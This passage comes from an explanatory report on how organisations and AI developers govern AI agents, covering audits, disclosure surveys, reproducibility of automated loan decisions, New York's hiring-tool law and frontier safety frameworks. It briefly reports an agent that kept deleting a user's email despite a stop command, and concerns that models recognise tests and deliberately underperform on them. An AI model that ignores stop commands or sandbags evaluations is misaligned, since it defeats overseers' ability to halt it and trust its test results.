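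Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade the model by its worst result, which gives it an E on a scale from A to E. An auditor who ran only the plain request would have reported a perfect result, and averaging all three results would have given 45%. They call their thresholds a first attempt, and the model is several years old. Still, grading by the worst result seems right for an agent that reads messages from strangers, since an attacker will use whichever method works.

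### What developers of agents publish

Most people who use an agent never see an audit report, because companies normally share SOC 2 reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed survey of agent products so far, examines what the public can find out. It covers 30 widely used or commercially important products, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. For each one, the researchers looked for 45 pieces of information in documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers available by 31 December 2025. They didn't test how the agents behaved.

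Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 items of information on each of 30 products. Eight of the items concerned safety, such as guardrails, test results and known incidents. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. The share of missing entries was highest for platforms on which businesses build their own agents, at 66%, and lowest for chat products, at 44%.

Of the 30 products, 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information on testing by outsiders. Only four had their own system card, a published account of that agent's risks and tests: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The other developers relied at most on documents about the underlying model. These are a poor substitute, because a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still carry it out through a tool call.

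The Index uses "None found" where the researchers found no public information and "None" only where they confirmed that something didn't exist. A developer marked "None found" may have tested its agent thoroughly and shown the results only to large customers. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries before publication. About a quarter replied, but only four gave substantive comments. The low response rate makes it a little more likely that the researchers hadn't overlooked published documents, but it doesn't show what the companies did in private.

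A control that a developer has disclosed may still not work. For 20 of the products, the developers documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent also had a stop command, but it kept deleting her email because she used the wrong words. Some business platforms only let customers stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, which a company with one faulty agent would be reluctant to do. Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop option for four products that can run by themselves, including IBM watsonx and HubSpot Breeze.

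Certificates were much more common than test results. Only five products had no documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001. HubSpot lists several such standards for Breeze, its platform for building business agents. It also reports that an outside firm tried to break into the platform, but it doesn't publish the test's method or results.

The Index describes a fast-moving market at one point in time, and it leaves out specialised agents and those that companies build for their own use. Its figures are best read as a measure of what an outsider could verify at the end of 2025, which was usually very little, even for products from some of the world's largest software companies.

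Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, examined the Form ADV filings of 100 of the largest US money managers. Investment advisers use Form ADV to describe their business to regulators and clients. Seventy-five of the firms disclosed some use of AI, and 24 of those 75 also disclosed a formal governance policy.

Aldridge and Krawciw describe this review in a single sentence and don't explain what counted as AI use or a formal policy. The filings cover AI in general, so a manager that uses a chatbot to summarise reports could count the same as one whose agents place trades. A manager may also have a policy that its filing doesn't mention. The figures are good evidence that about a third of the managers who disclosed AI use also publicly disclosed a policy, but weak evidence of how many have one. They don't show whether anyone follows these policies.

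### When a past decision can't be reproduced

Suppose a bank's agent refuses a loan in January, and in July an examiner asks why. The bank's test results from before the agent went into use look good, but the examiner wants to know about one applicant, and by July the agent may be running on a different model.

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, calls the resulting shortfall the "Verifiability Gap":

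gap = evidence required − evidence kept, or zero if the bank kept enough

The evidence required grows with the agent's authority. If an agent only summarises a loan application, a person still makes the decision and can explain it, but if the agent refuses the loan, the bank must be able to show how the agent reached that result. Han reports four experiments on whether somebody can reproduce a decision later. This is one part of the gap between written frameworks and working controls, which Han doesn't measure directly.

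The clearest experiment used a simple credit-scoring model, not an agent. Han trained one version on 5,808 real applications and an updated version on 7,745, with the same code and cutoffs. On 1,937 further applications, the two versions separated risky borrowers from safe ones almost equally well, scoring 0.7901 and 0.7899 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor comparing those scores would see no reason for concern.

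Yet the refresh changed the decision on 23 applications. In one case, the old version gave a risk score of 0.5580 and the new one gave 0.5488. The cutoff for refusal was 0.55, so the decision changed from "deny" to "refer". A bank that had kept only the new version couldn't reproduce the refusal, and any explanation from that version would be for a referral the bank never made.

The 23 cases are only 1.2% of the total, and all of them were close to a cutoff, where almost any refresh will change some outcomes. Saving old versions is also an easy remedy. When Han ran the saved old version, it reproduced the refusal exactly. Changing one input at a time confirmed that the stated reasons had affected the refusal.

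That remedy is often unavailable for agents, because most of them run on a model that another company hosts and updates. A bank can rerun an old release only while the provider still offers it. Han gave 32 invented financial cases to four releases of Claude Opus that came out over 185 days. The second release made the same decisions as the first in all 32 cases, but the third and fourth each matched the first in only 29. The changed decisions were all more cautious, and may have been better. The three cases that changed were not the same in both releases, so the stable overall rate didn't show which past decisions needed checking.

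#### Consistent for the wrong reason

An auditor might instead check whether today's system is consistent. One way is to run each case several times, record the share of runs that give the most common answer, and average those shares across all cases. If an agent approves an application in four runs out of five and refers it in the other, that application scores 0.8. Han found two ways in which a high average can mislead.

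The way a company arranges its agents can change their decisions. With randomness set to zero, a single agent and a chain of ten agents each scored a perfect 1 for consistency on the 32 invented cases. Both used the same small model and the same instructions about the cases, but their decisions agreed in only 16 of the 32. An engineer who splits one agent into ten could therefore change whom the bank lends to without anybody changing the lending policy, and the consistency score wouldn't show the change.

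A system can also become consistent by ignoring the differences between cases. With normal randomness, the score rose from 0.750 with five agents to 0.875 with 40, but the system increasingly gave the same answer to every case. Systems with fewer agents cleared some of the eight money-laundering alerts and escalated others, while the system with 40 agents escalated all eight.

The most extreme result came from 32 real credit applications. A single small model with randomness set to zero gave the same decision, with word-for-word identical records, every time. It approved all 32 applications, including 12 that the older credit-scoring model had refused. Its consistency score was perfect because it effectively didn't distinguish between applications.

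No competent auditor would rely on consistency alone, and a quick look at the approval rate would have revealed this system's problem. The models in these multi-agent tests were mostly far smaller than those a bank would probably choose, and 32 cases are too few to estimate how often such failures happen. The experiments are most useful as counterexamples, showing that a system can have good accuracy, consistency or complete records and still have a serious problem. An auditor therefore also needs to check whether the system treats different cases differently.

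Han recommends that institutions save everything needed to rerun a decision, including the inputs, the tools' responses, the messages between agents, the cutoffs in force and, where possible, the model itself. Han also recommends that they review an agent's authority whenever its model or setup changes, instead of waiting for an annual review. If the provider won't let a bank preserve the model, the bank can run one on its own computers or give the agent less authority.

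Reproducing a decision matters most where the model itself decides the outcome, as with a loan. When the shop's agent prepares a refund and an employee releases it, the approval is the evidence that the rule was followed, and nobody has to rerun the model to confirm that a listed employee gave it. This is another reason to keep precise rules in ordinary software outside the model.

### New York's law on hiring tools

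There is little evidence on how written AI rules work in practice. The best-measured example is probably New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. It covers software that scores or ranks job applicants, not agents that act through tools, so it is only an indirect guide to how well rules for agents would work. Researchers have examined it at almost every step, from whether employers publish anything to whether the regulator notices mistakes.

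New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses an automated employment decision tool to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool passes people in each group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

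#### The search for audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents as a determined applicant might. In the autumn of 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City.

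Wright and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Some employers may not use such tools. Others may have emailed their notices after people applied, which the students couldn't see because they didn't submit applications. The sample also consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops and warehouses.

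Employers also have good legal grounds to argue that the law may not apply to them even if they use the software. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore buy the same program and have different duties, because one treats the score as decisive and the other as one factor among several. Each employer judges for itself whether its use is covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company that used such tools elsewhere had stopped using them for jobs in the city.

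Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was never subject to it. The uncertainty helps employers that would rather not publish. The researchers calculate that fines for one continuing violation total at most $547,500 a year, while a published audit with bad results could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

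Rules for agents could easily have the same weakness. If each company decides which actions are "high-impact" enough to need approval, an outsider who finds no approval step can't tell whether the company ignored the rule or set a high threshold. An agent that rejected applicants by itself would be harder to exempt from Local Law 144, because the employer would be relying on its output alone.

#### What the published audits contain

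When employers did publish audits, readers could often learn little from them about whether the tools were fair. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. Of these audits, 83% lacked information on race or sex for some applicants.

Missing information can change the result substantially. Suppose another 25 applicants, in addition to the 100 men and 100 women, didn't give their sex. If all 25 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's pass rate would be 40 out of 125, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.64. If all 25 were women who passed, the ratio would rise to 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which they acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed that the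 missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

The law also lets auditors use test data when there isn't enough real data. About one report in six did so, and in some cases the auditors generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores tend to make every group look equal whatever the tool does, so these audits provide no evidence about the tool. Employers may also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same product. An employer that sets a much stricter passing score than the others could publish a reassuring audit that reflects hardly any of its own decisions.

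More than half of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, which job applicants and lawyers might otherwise never have learned. But some vendors made much broader claims than their audits could support. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from any bias, although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group.

#### The regulator's own checks

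A regulator can demand information that students and researchers can't, but New York City's consumer and worker protection department doesn't seem to have made much use of that power. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

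The department mostly waited for complaints, many of which would never have reached it. When the Comptroller's auditors called the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, staff misdirected 75% of the calls. The department also hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether a company had broken the rules.

DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers on such rules, so it has an interest in warning them about tougher enforcement. The 17 findings are also potential violations, and employers might be able to explain some of them. Even so, employers' discretion can't easily explain the difference between one and 17 findings on the same documents, because these companies had already published audits. The difference suggests that the department carried out its checks but that they achieved little as a control.

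The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including written procedures, staff training and, where appropriate, interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. The interviews and demonstrations could matter most, because an employer's duties depend on how much weight it gives a tool's score, and an investigator can learn that only by asking the people who hire and watching them use the tool.

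## What organisations report, and why controls are left out

Few regulators inspect how companies control their agents, so most figures that cover many companies come from surveys in which the companies describe themselves. For its AI Risk and Governance Survey, published in September 2026, EY questioned 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Jackson and McLain (2026) present the survey in *AI governance has entered its next phase*. Neely (2026) reports in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* that 98% of respondents said their companies had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said their companies couldn't detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. 91% said their companies were testing or using agents, and about half of those hadn't updated their governance for the risks of agents.

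A policy that nobody has updated for agents probably has a coverage gap. If a policy bans unapproved agents but the company can't find them, the gap is in implementation. EY's figures suggest that both gaps are common, even among large, closely watched companies.

In the same survey, 47% acknowledged that their organisation had bypassed governance at some point to meet a deployment deadline. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, describes these respondents as knowing that it had happened, so the true share could be higher. But the figure doesn't distinguish a company that skipped one review in five years from one that skips them every week.

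EY's clients will probably hear most often that 92% of organisations using formal assurance reviews found problems. Neely adds that these reviews changed deployment decisions, which makes the finding more persuasive, since a trivial problem would rarely do that. But the figure is a share of organisations, not reviews. If a company carries out 20 reviews and each has a 12% chance of finding a problem, the company has a 92% chance of finding at least one. EY also sells such reviews, and McLain is a deputy leader for AI in its assurance business.

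### How the main surveys compare

Other surveys differ widely on how well companies govern AI. Deloitte found that 21% of companies had a mature governance model for agents. TechTarget's *Agentic governance must go beyond traditional IT practice* reports a McKinsey survey in which a third of companies were taking steps to develop the practices they needed. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* covers a OneTrust survey, and IDM covers an AvePoint survey. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) confirms that AvePoint commissioned the latter. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites IBM's 2026 report on the cost of data breaches.

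| Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY, September 2026 | 202 decision-makers at large US public companies | Has a formal AI governance policy | 98% | Audits and assurance reviews |
| Deloitte | 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, all involved in AI programmes | Has a "mature" governance model for agents | 21% | Advice on AI |
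| McKinsey | Nearly 500 organisations | Is taking steps to develop responsible AI practices, including controls on agents | A third | Advice on AI |
| OneTrust | Number not given in Help Net Security's article | Picks the top maturity level, with governance "embedded by design" | 17% | Governance software |
| AvePoint | 750 leaders responsible for data, security or AI | Is very or extremely confident of preventing unauthorised AI access to data | 82.7% | Data governance software |
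| IBM | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | Had no AI governance policy | 68% | Security and governance software |

EY's 98% implies that almost every company has a policy, while IBM's 68% implies that most have none. Much of the difference comes from the samples. EY questioned large public companies, which have lawyers, auditors and shareholders who expect a policy, while every organisation in IBM's study had already suffered a breach. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* reports a third survey, with results between the two. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, polled 3,400 professionals and found that 38% worked for an organisation with a comprehensive AI policy, 30% for one with a limited policy and 25% for one with none.

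IBM's figure also can't show that a missing policy makes a breach more likely without knowing what share of organisations that had no breach lacked a policy. If that share were also 68%, the data would show no link between having a policy and avoiding a breach.

Survey results depend on the wording of the questions as much as on the sample. IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026) describes an IBM survey of more than 3,200 executives in Europe and the Middle East, in which 54% had separate governance frameworks for generative AI tools and for agents. But in a survey of 206 organisations by the software firm R Systems, which TechTarget also reports, only 7% had policies specific to agents. An executive could call a brief outline a "framework" more easily than a policy.

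A single report can give two different figures for nearly the same thing. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) states that 23% of organisations enforce AI security at the point of action, and that 7% have reached "advanced maturity with real-time policy enforcement". Both descriptions sound like runtime control. The report subtracts the more alarming figure, 7%, from the 73% of organisations deploying AI tools to get a "66-point gap". Using the 23% would make the gap 50 points.

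Figures can also change as people repeat them. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security as evidence that organisations actively monitor only 47.1% of their agents. Later in the paper, they give 47.1% as the share of agents that organisations don't monitor.

### Self-grading, and who is asked

All these surveys rely on people grading their own organisations, and some of those people may not know enough to do it. For *Companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* (2025), EY asked executives to match controls to AI risks, and only 12% answered correctly. Executives who can't match controls to risks can hardly judge whether their company's controls are mature.

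AvePoint's survey offers another check because it asked about both confidence and results. Among respondents who were "very confident" of preventing unauthorised access to data through AI, 72% had suffered such an incident in the past year. Among the "extremely confident" it was 62%. More than half of all respondents were confident and had an incident anyway. Some may have become confident because they fixed the problem afterwards, and the most confident group was less likely to have had an incident. But 62% is still too high for confidence to count as evidence that a control works.

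Confidence also seems to fall when people are asked whether they could pass an audit. The Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* reports that 78% of US executives surveyed by the accounting firm Grant Thornton lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. Grant Thornton and AvePoint asked different people about different things, so the contrast is only suggestive. An audit also requires documents that a company with good controls might not have ready.

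Less senior staff may give more pessimistic answers than senior leaders. Only 20% of ISACA's respondents said their organisation had a process for shutting down or overriding an AI system that went wrong, and 56% didn't know how long a shutdown would take. In EY's December survey of senior leaders, 65% said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. EY's respondents all worked for organisations that use agents, which could account for part of the difference. It would be useful to ask the chief executive and the security engineer of the same company the same question, and then have the engineer attempt a shutdown.

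Sponsors can get the results they want without falsifying anything, because they choose the questions and the headlines. OneTrust, for example, sells technology for governing AI, and found that 98% of respondents planned to spend more on it. Respondents have motives too. A security manager who wants a bigger budget has a reason to report problems, and a chief executive has a reason to play them down. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a vendor's survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents that nobody approved, but sensibly tells readers to treat the figure as rough.

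### What counts as an incident

Reported rates of incidents run from 36% to 99%, and EY published both ends of that range within three months.

| Survey | What counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| EY, September 2026 | An AI incident with material negative effects | 36% |
| Sapio Research | An AI-related compliance or governance issue | 40% |
| OneTrust | AI systems or agents taking unapproved actions | Nearly half |
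| IBM, Europe and the Middle East | An AI-related incident that reached the board or top executives | 80% |
| AvePoint | At least one security breach involving agents | 88.4% |
| EY, December 2026 | An agent issue or near miss, including actions blocked in time | 99% |

The Sapio figure comes from Help Net Security's *AI compliance issues hit 2 in 5 large companies* (2026), and the last one from EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026).

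Suppose the online shop's payment service refuses a €900 refund that its agent requested by mistake. The shop would answer yes to EY's December question and no to its September one, though nothing about the shop had changed. A company with good monitoring would notice more such events, so a high count of near misses can be a sign of good control. The 36% figure is closer to measuring what most people mean by harm, but each respondent decided what was "material", so a loss that would ruin the shop might not qualify at a company worth billions.

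The figures also don't rank neatly by severity. In AvePoint's survey, 88.4% of respondents reported an agent "breach", a serious word in security, while only 36% of EY's respondents reported any AI incident with material effects. AvePoint's respondents probably used the word loosely, or the two samples differ greatly, so an average of these figures would not be meaningful.

### Conclusions that survive

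One finding that holds up despite these problems is that written policies are more common than the ability to enforce them. The evidence is most convincing within a single survey, because the same people, with the same biases, answered the questions about both policy and enforcement. Nearly all the companies EY surveyed had a policy, yet a quarter said they couldn't detect an unauthorised agent, an embarrassing weakness they had little reason to invent.

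A substantial minority of organisations also don't know which agents are running. EY's 26% is close to AvePoint's 21.1%, although the two sponsors sell different things and surveyed different people. The true share may be higher, since an organisation may believe it can find all its agents when it has missed some.

The surveys don't provide a reliable rate of harm or a sound basis for ranking countries or industries, and they don't establish that governance is getting worse. IBM's breach study found that five of the six governance controls it measured in both 2025 and 2026 became less common. AvePoint found that the share of organisations unable to tell whether staff used unsanctioned AI tools rose from 6.3% to 17.6%. But the identity software company Okta found that the share of executives whose company lacked a formal AI strategy fell from 90% to 47% over about the same period, according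 to Fintech News Singapore. These results could all be true, because writing a strategy is easier than building a control.

### Speed, and reviews that can't keep up

Companies that know what they should do may still not do it, most obviously because they are in a hurry. In EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), a poll of 500 leaders at large US technology firms, 85% prioritised speed to market and managed risks as the technology evolved. Only 15% prioritised "exhaustive" vetting before launch and "total" regulatory alignment. The question was loaded, because a careful company that tests its agents for a month before launch would probably have to pick the first answer.

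Executives in the poll also estimated that 52% of their departments' AI projects were running without formal approval or oversight, and 78% said adoption was outpacing their ability to manage the risks. The 52% figure is a guess, since these projects had by definition not come to the executives for approval.

When deployment gets ahead of governance, 56% of the executives in IBM's European and Middle Eastern survey continue within agreed risk limits, and a third wait until governance is ready. Continuing can be reasonable if a control enforces the limits. For example, the shop could launch the refund agent with a €20 cap while the finance department reviews the rest of the design.

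Slow reviews can lead teams to skip review altogether. Over nine months, researchers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, confidentially interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* that some organisations still used review processes designed for six-month IT programmes on work that takes days. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. AWS sells the computing that such experiments use, so it gains from faster approvals, and the interviews can't show how common the problem is. But OneTrust, which sells governance products, found something similar: 33% of its respondents said employees had used unapproved AI tools because approved ones weren't available quickly enough.

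The delay can grow even if the reviewers work hard. Suppose a committee can review 10 projects a month and teams submit 15. After six months, 30 projects are waiting and a new one waits three months. Agents make this worse because they are quick to build and giving an agent a new tool or permission can require another review.

The committee may do better to sort the projects first than to hire more reviewers. The Brazilian bank Bradesco, one of AWS's examples, asks whether a project involves personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person has to stay in the loop. The answers determine the project's risk level and its controls. If nine of the 15 monthly projects were low-risk and could start at once with standard controls, the committee would have only six to review and no backlog. Teams may learn which answers get a project through, so somebody has to check a sample.

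Business leaders seem to want reviews that are both faster and better. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers for the consultancy Avanade, in which 87% said AI projects needed faster authorisation. Of that group, 91% also said approval, monitoring and control had to become more effective. These aims conflict only if reviews stay manual. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) reports that staff were more likely to use governance tools built into the software they already worked with. If the shop's standard template gives each new agent its own account and no power to release money, the team gets those controls without waiting for anyone.

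Sometimes review happens at the wrong point in a process. Sapio's respondents said that process problems contributed to 84% of AI compliance incidents, often because companies had added AI to work designed around people. An approval that used to follow an employee's draft may now follow an action the agent has already completed. Most of the leaders conceded that adding AI to an existing process meets less resistance than redesigning the process, which helps explain why companies do it despite these problems.

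### Who can stop a project

A control also needs someone with the authority to insist on it. IBM found that 98% of executives had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but the most common answer to who is answerable for harm by agents, the chief information or technology officer, got only 17% of responses. This is limited evidence of confusion, because one company may give the job to its technology chief and another to its head of risk. Both would then have a clear owner, even though neither role gets a large share of responses.

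In Avanade's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. Michael Privat, chief data and engineering officer at the healthcare administration company Availity, told TechTarget that in most organisations engineering, legal, compliance and production share responsibility for governing agents. Each department can then assume that another has checked the refund agent's permissions. The problem grows when an agent also depends on outside firms, because the law divides duties among them.

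Having an owner isn't enough if the owner can be overruled. In EY's March poll, 50% said their governance or ethics leaders had full independent authority to halt a high-priority or revenue-generating AI project that failed safety and ethical guardrails. Another 42% said halting such a project required the board or chief executive. Top management normally decides on a company's most valuable projects, but this means the people who set the launch date also decide whether to enforce a rule that would delay it. A governance officer who expects to be overruled may not try to halt the project.

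Governance staff can also fail to persuade the people they are supposed to govern. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes researchers who joined a technology organisation to improve its templates, checklists and audits for responsible AI (RAI). After sitting in on governance and project meetings, they concluded that resistance from the staff meant to use these tools was the more pressing problem. The study covered one organisation and included only five interviews, but the researchers observed the work directly instead of relying on a questionnaire.

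### What it costs to skip a control

A manager can have a financial reason to skip a control. Suppose a new agent would save the shop €50,000 a month, and reviewing it first would delay its launch by a month but remove a 2% chance of a €1 million loss. Skipping the review gains €50,000 for certain and adds an expected loss of €20,000, so a manager who looks only at the shop's accounts would skip it. If customers bear half of any loss, the shop's expected loss falls to €10,000.

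Larger fines would change this calculation, but few are likely, because most guidance on agents is voluntary and the EU's high-risk rules would not cover this agent. A shorter review would also help. If the review took a week, skipping it would gain the shop only about €12,000, less than the €20,000 expected loss if the shop bears the full loss itself.

A manager gets credit for launching early, but the loss may come two years later, when someone else is in charge. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, cites research showing that responsible AI work stalls when mandates are unclear and performance measures leave it out. Even when an AI incident had reached the board or top executives, only 40% of the affected organisations in IBM's survey reported changing a governance policy or framework. Some of the others may have responded correctly by repairing a control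 under a policy that was already adequate.

### Decoupling

Organisation theory has a broader explanation for policies that nobody enforces. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, and that these structures make an organisation look legitimate whether or not they help with the work. Following them strictly might get in the way of the work. Organisations therefore keep the formal structure separate from the daily work and avoid inspecting the work too closely, a practice called decoupling.

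In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, which resembles an implementation gap, an organisation adopts a rule but doesn't carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, which resembles an effectiveness gap, the organisation carries out the rule faithfully, but the activity does little for the rule's purpose. This happens when the shop's employee approves 300 refunds a day without reading them. Bromley and Powell thought means–ends decoupling was becoming more common as outsiders demanded more evidence that organisations follow their rules.

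Decoupling can make those two gaps last. An engineering backlog can explain why a control doesn't exist yet, but under decoupling it may never exist, because the policy already satisfies the people who asked for it.

Several studies apply this idea to AI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, warns of "symbolic compliance", in which companies set up committees, documents and reviews that satisfy regulators but don't materially change what the company does. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that growing regulatory pressure produces more of these structures without a matching increase in control. So far this is a proposition for others to test.

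IBM's survey of AI leaders suggests the gap between stated rules and practice that decoupling would predict. According to ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance*, almost 80% of 100 British respondents said that their organisation had set aside tasks where human oversight was non-negotiable. But 42% said that it didn't clearly define its AI guardrails or apply them consistently, so at least a fifth said both. Oversight isn't non-negotiable if the rules requiring it are applied inconsistently, although the respondents may have had different rules in mind.

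Decoupling can happen even when nobody is cynical. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, argue that people working on AI often hold genuine ethical commitments, but that their profession, role and institution determine which concerns they can act on. Some concerns make it into the design, while others are narrowed or postponed. An engineer at the shop may worry about customers who can't send a photograph, but have no budget for them and nobody to tell. On this account, more training or stricter compliance would do little, and the shop would need a way for those customers' problems to reach the people who design the agent.

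### An ordinary stage of adoption?

The more optimistic view is that controls always arrive later than the technology and will catch up. Companies can write a policy in a few weeks, but need much longer to give every agent its own account, build approval screens and train reviewers. Sapio's respondents expected to take four years on average to adapt their most important processes to AI. This view also fits Privat's description of companies' policies as a generation behind, with everyone improvising, some with more discipline than others.

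Okta reported that the share of organisations without a strategy fell from 90% to 47%. In Avanade's survey, 90% of companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion needed a better approach to control, against 70% of those above $5 billion. These figures may mean that organisations are catching up and that larger companies are further along. But larger companies also have more money and more lawyers, and a strategy is the kind of document that a decoupled organisation would produce.

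Governance controls became less common in IBM's breach study, which seems to count against this view. For example, the share of organisations requiring IT approval before anyone deploys AI tools fell from 45% to 38%. But the overall share can fall even if more of the companies already using AI require approval, because new users may be less likely to require it. Suppose 45 of 100 companies that use AI require approval. A year later, 50 of them do, but another 100 companies have started using AI and only 26 of those require it. The overall share is now 76 out of 200, or 38%.

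To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same companies for several years and test their controls, not just ask about them. If the lag is a stage, a company that has used agents for three years should have much better controls than in its first year, and the gap between its policies and its controls should shrink. If decoupling explains the lag, companies will add policies, committees and certificates, but unauthorised agents will remain as hard to detect as before.

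Companies' responses to inspections and incidents would also help show which are decoupled and which are merely behind. A regulator could announce some inspections and carry out others without notice. Companies that are merely behind should do about equally badly in both, apart from some tidying up before the announced ones. Decoupled companies should do much better when they know the date, because their controls exist mainly for the inspector. Researchers could also look at what changes after an incident. If a company rewrites its policy but leaves the agent's permissions unchanged, that would suggest decoupling.

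For now, the stage view explains missing controls better, especially those that are hard to build. It does much less to explain why 47% of EY's respondents said their organisation had bypassed governance to meet a deadline. Those organisations had a process, and somebody decided not to use it. Time alone won't fix that as long as skipping the process is quicker and has no consequences for the person who skips it.

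## Whether AI developers' safety frameworks govern their own conduct

The companies that build the most capable AI models have written their own rules for when a model is too dangerous to train, use or release. They have the same reasons as any other business to skip a slow control, and far more money at stake. Their customers also depend on these rules. An online shop that buys an AI agent to handle refunds can't test the underlying model for dangerous abilities, and developers publish few safety results about their agents, so the shop has to trust that someone else has tested it.

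### Thresholds, tests, safeguards and decisions

A frontier safety framework starts with a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping people with basic technical knowledge make a biological weapon. The company tests whether a new model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company must put certain safeguards in place, and somebody with authority decides whether they are good enough to go ahead.

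Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, describes how Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked at the time. A model at level ASL-2 might give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search. A model at ASL-3 could give substantial help to people with basic technical knowledge. At that level, Anthropic had to block dangerous answers and protect the model better against theft. If it couldn't do so at once, it had to weaken the model or postpone the release.

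In February 2025, safety staff warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might be dangerous. Competitors were about to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He delayed the release for more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. The process worked, but following it delayed the release by only a few days.

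The test is probably the weakest part of a framework, because a company can write a clear threshold and still not know when a model has crossed it. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that models recognise tests more often than researchers believe and could deliberately do badly on them. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may show only that training taught the model to do well on those benchmarks.

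### From promises to legal duties

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which nobody could enforce. They covered subjects such as outside testing and the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their public record in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. On weight security, 11 companies scored zero, though this may reflect a lack of public information rather than poor security.

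California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some promises of this kind enforceable. A company that develops the largest models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model, send summaries of its internal-use risk assessments to the state, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

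But SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds and doesn't require them to keep risk below any particular level. A company with a demanding framework can therefore break the law by doing something that a company with a vague framework could do legally. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would apply much the same model nationwide. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill also doesn't require developers to reduce catastrophic risk below a particular level.

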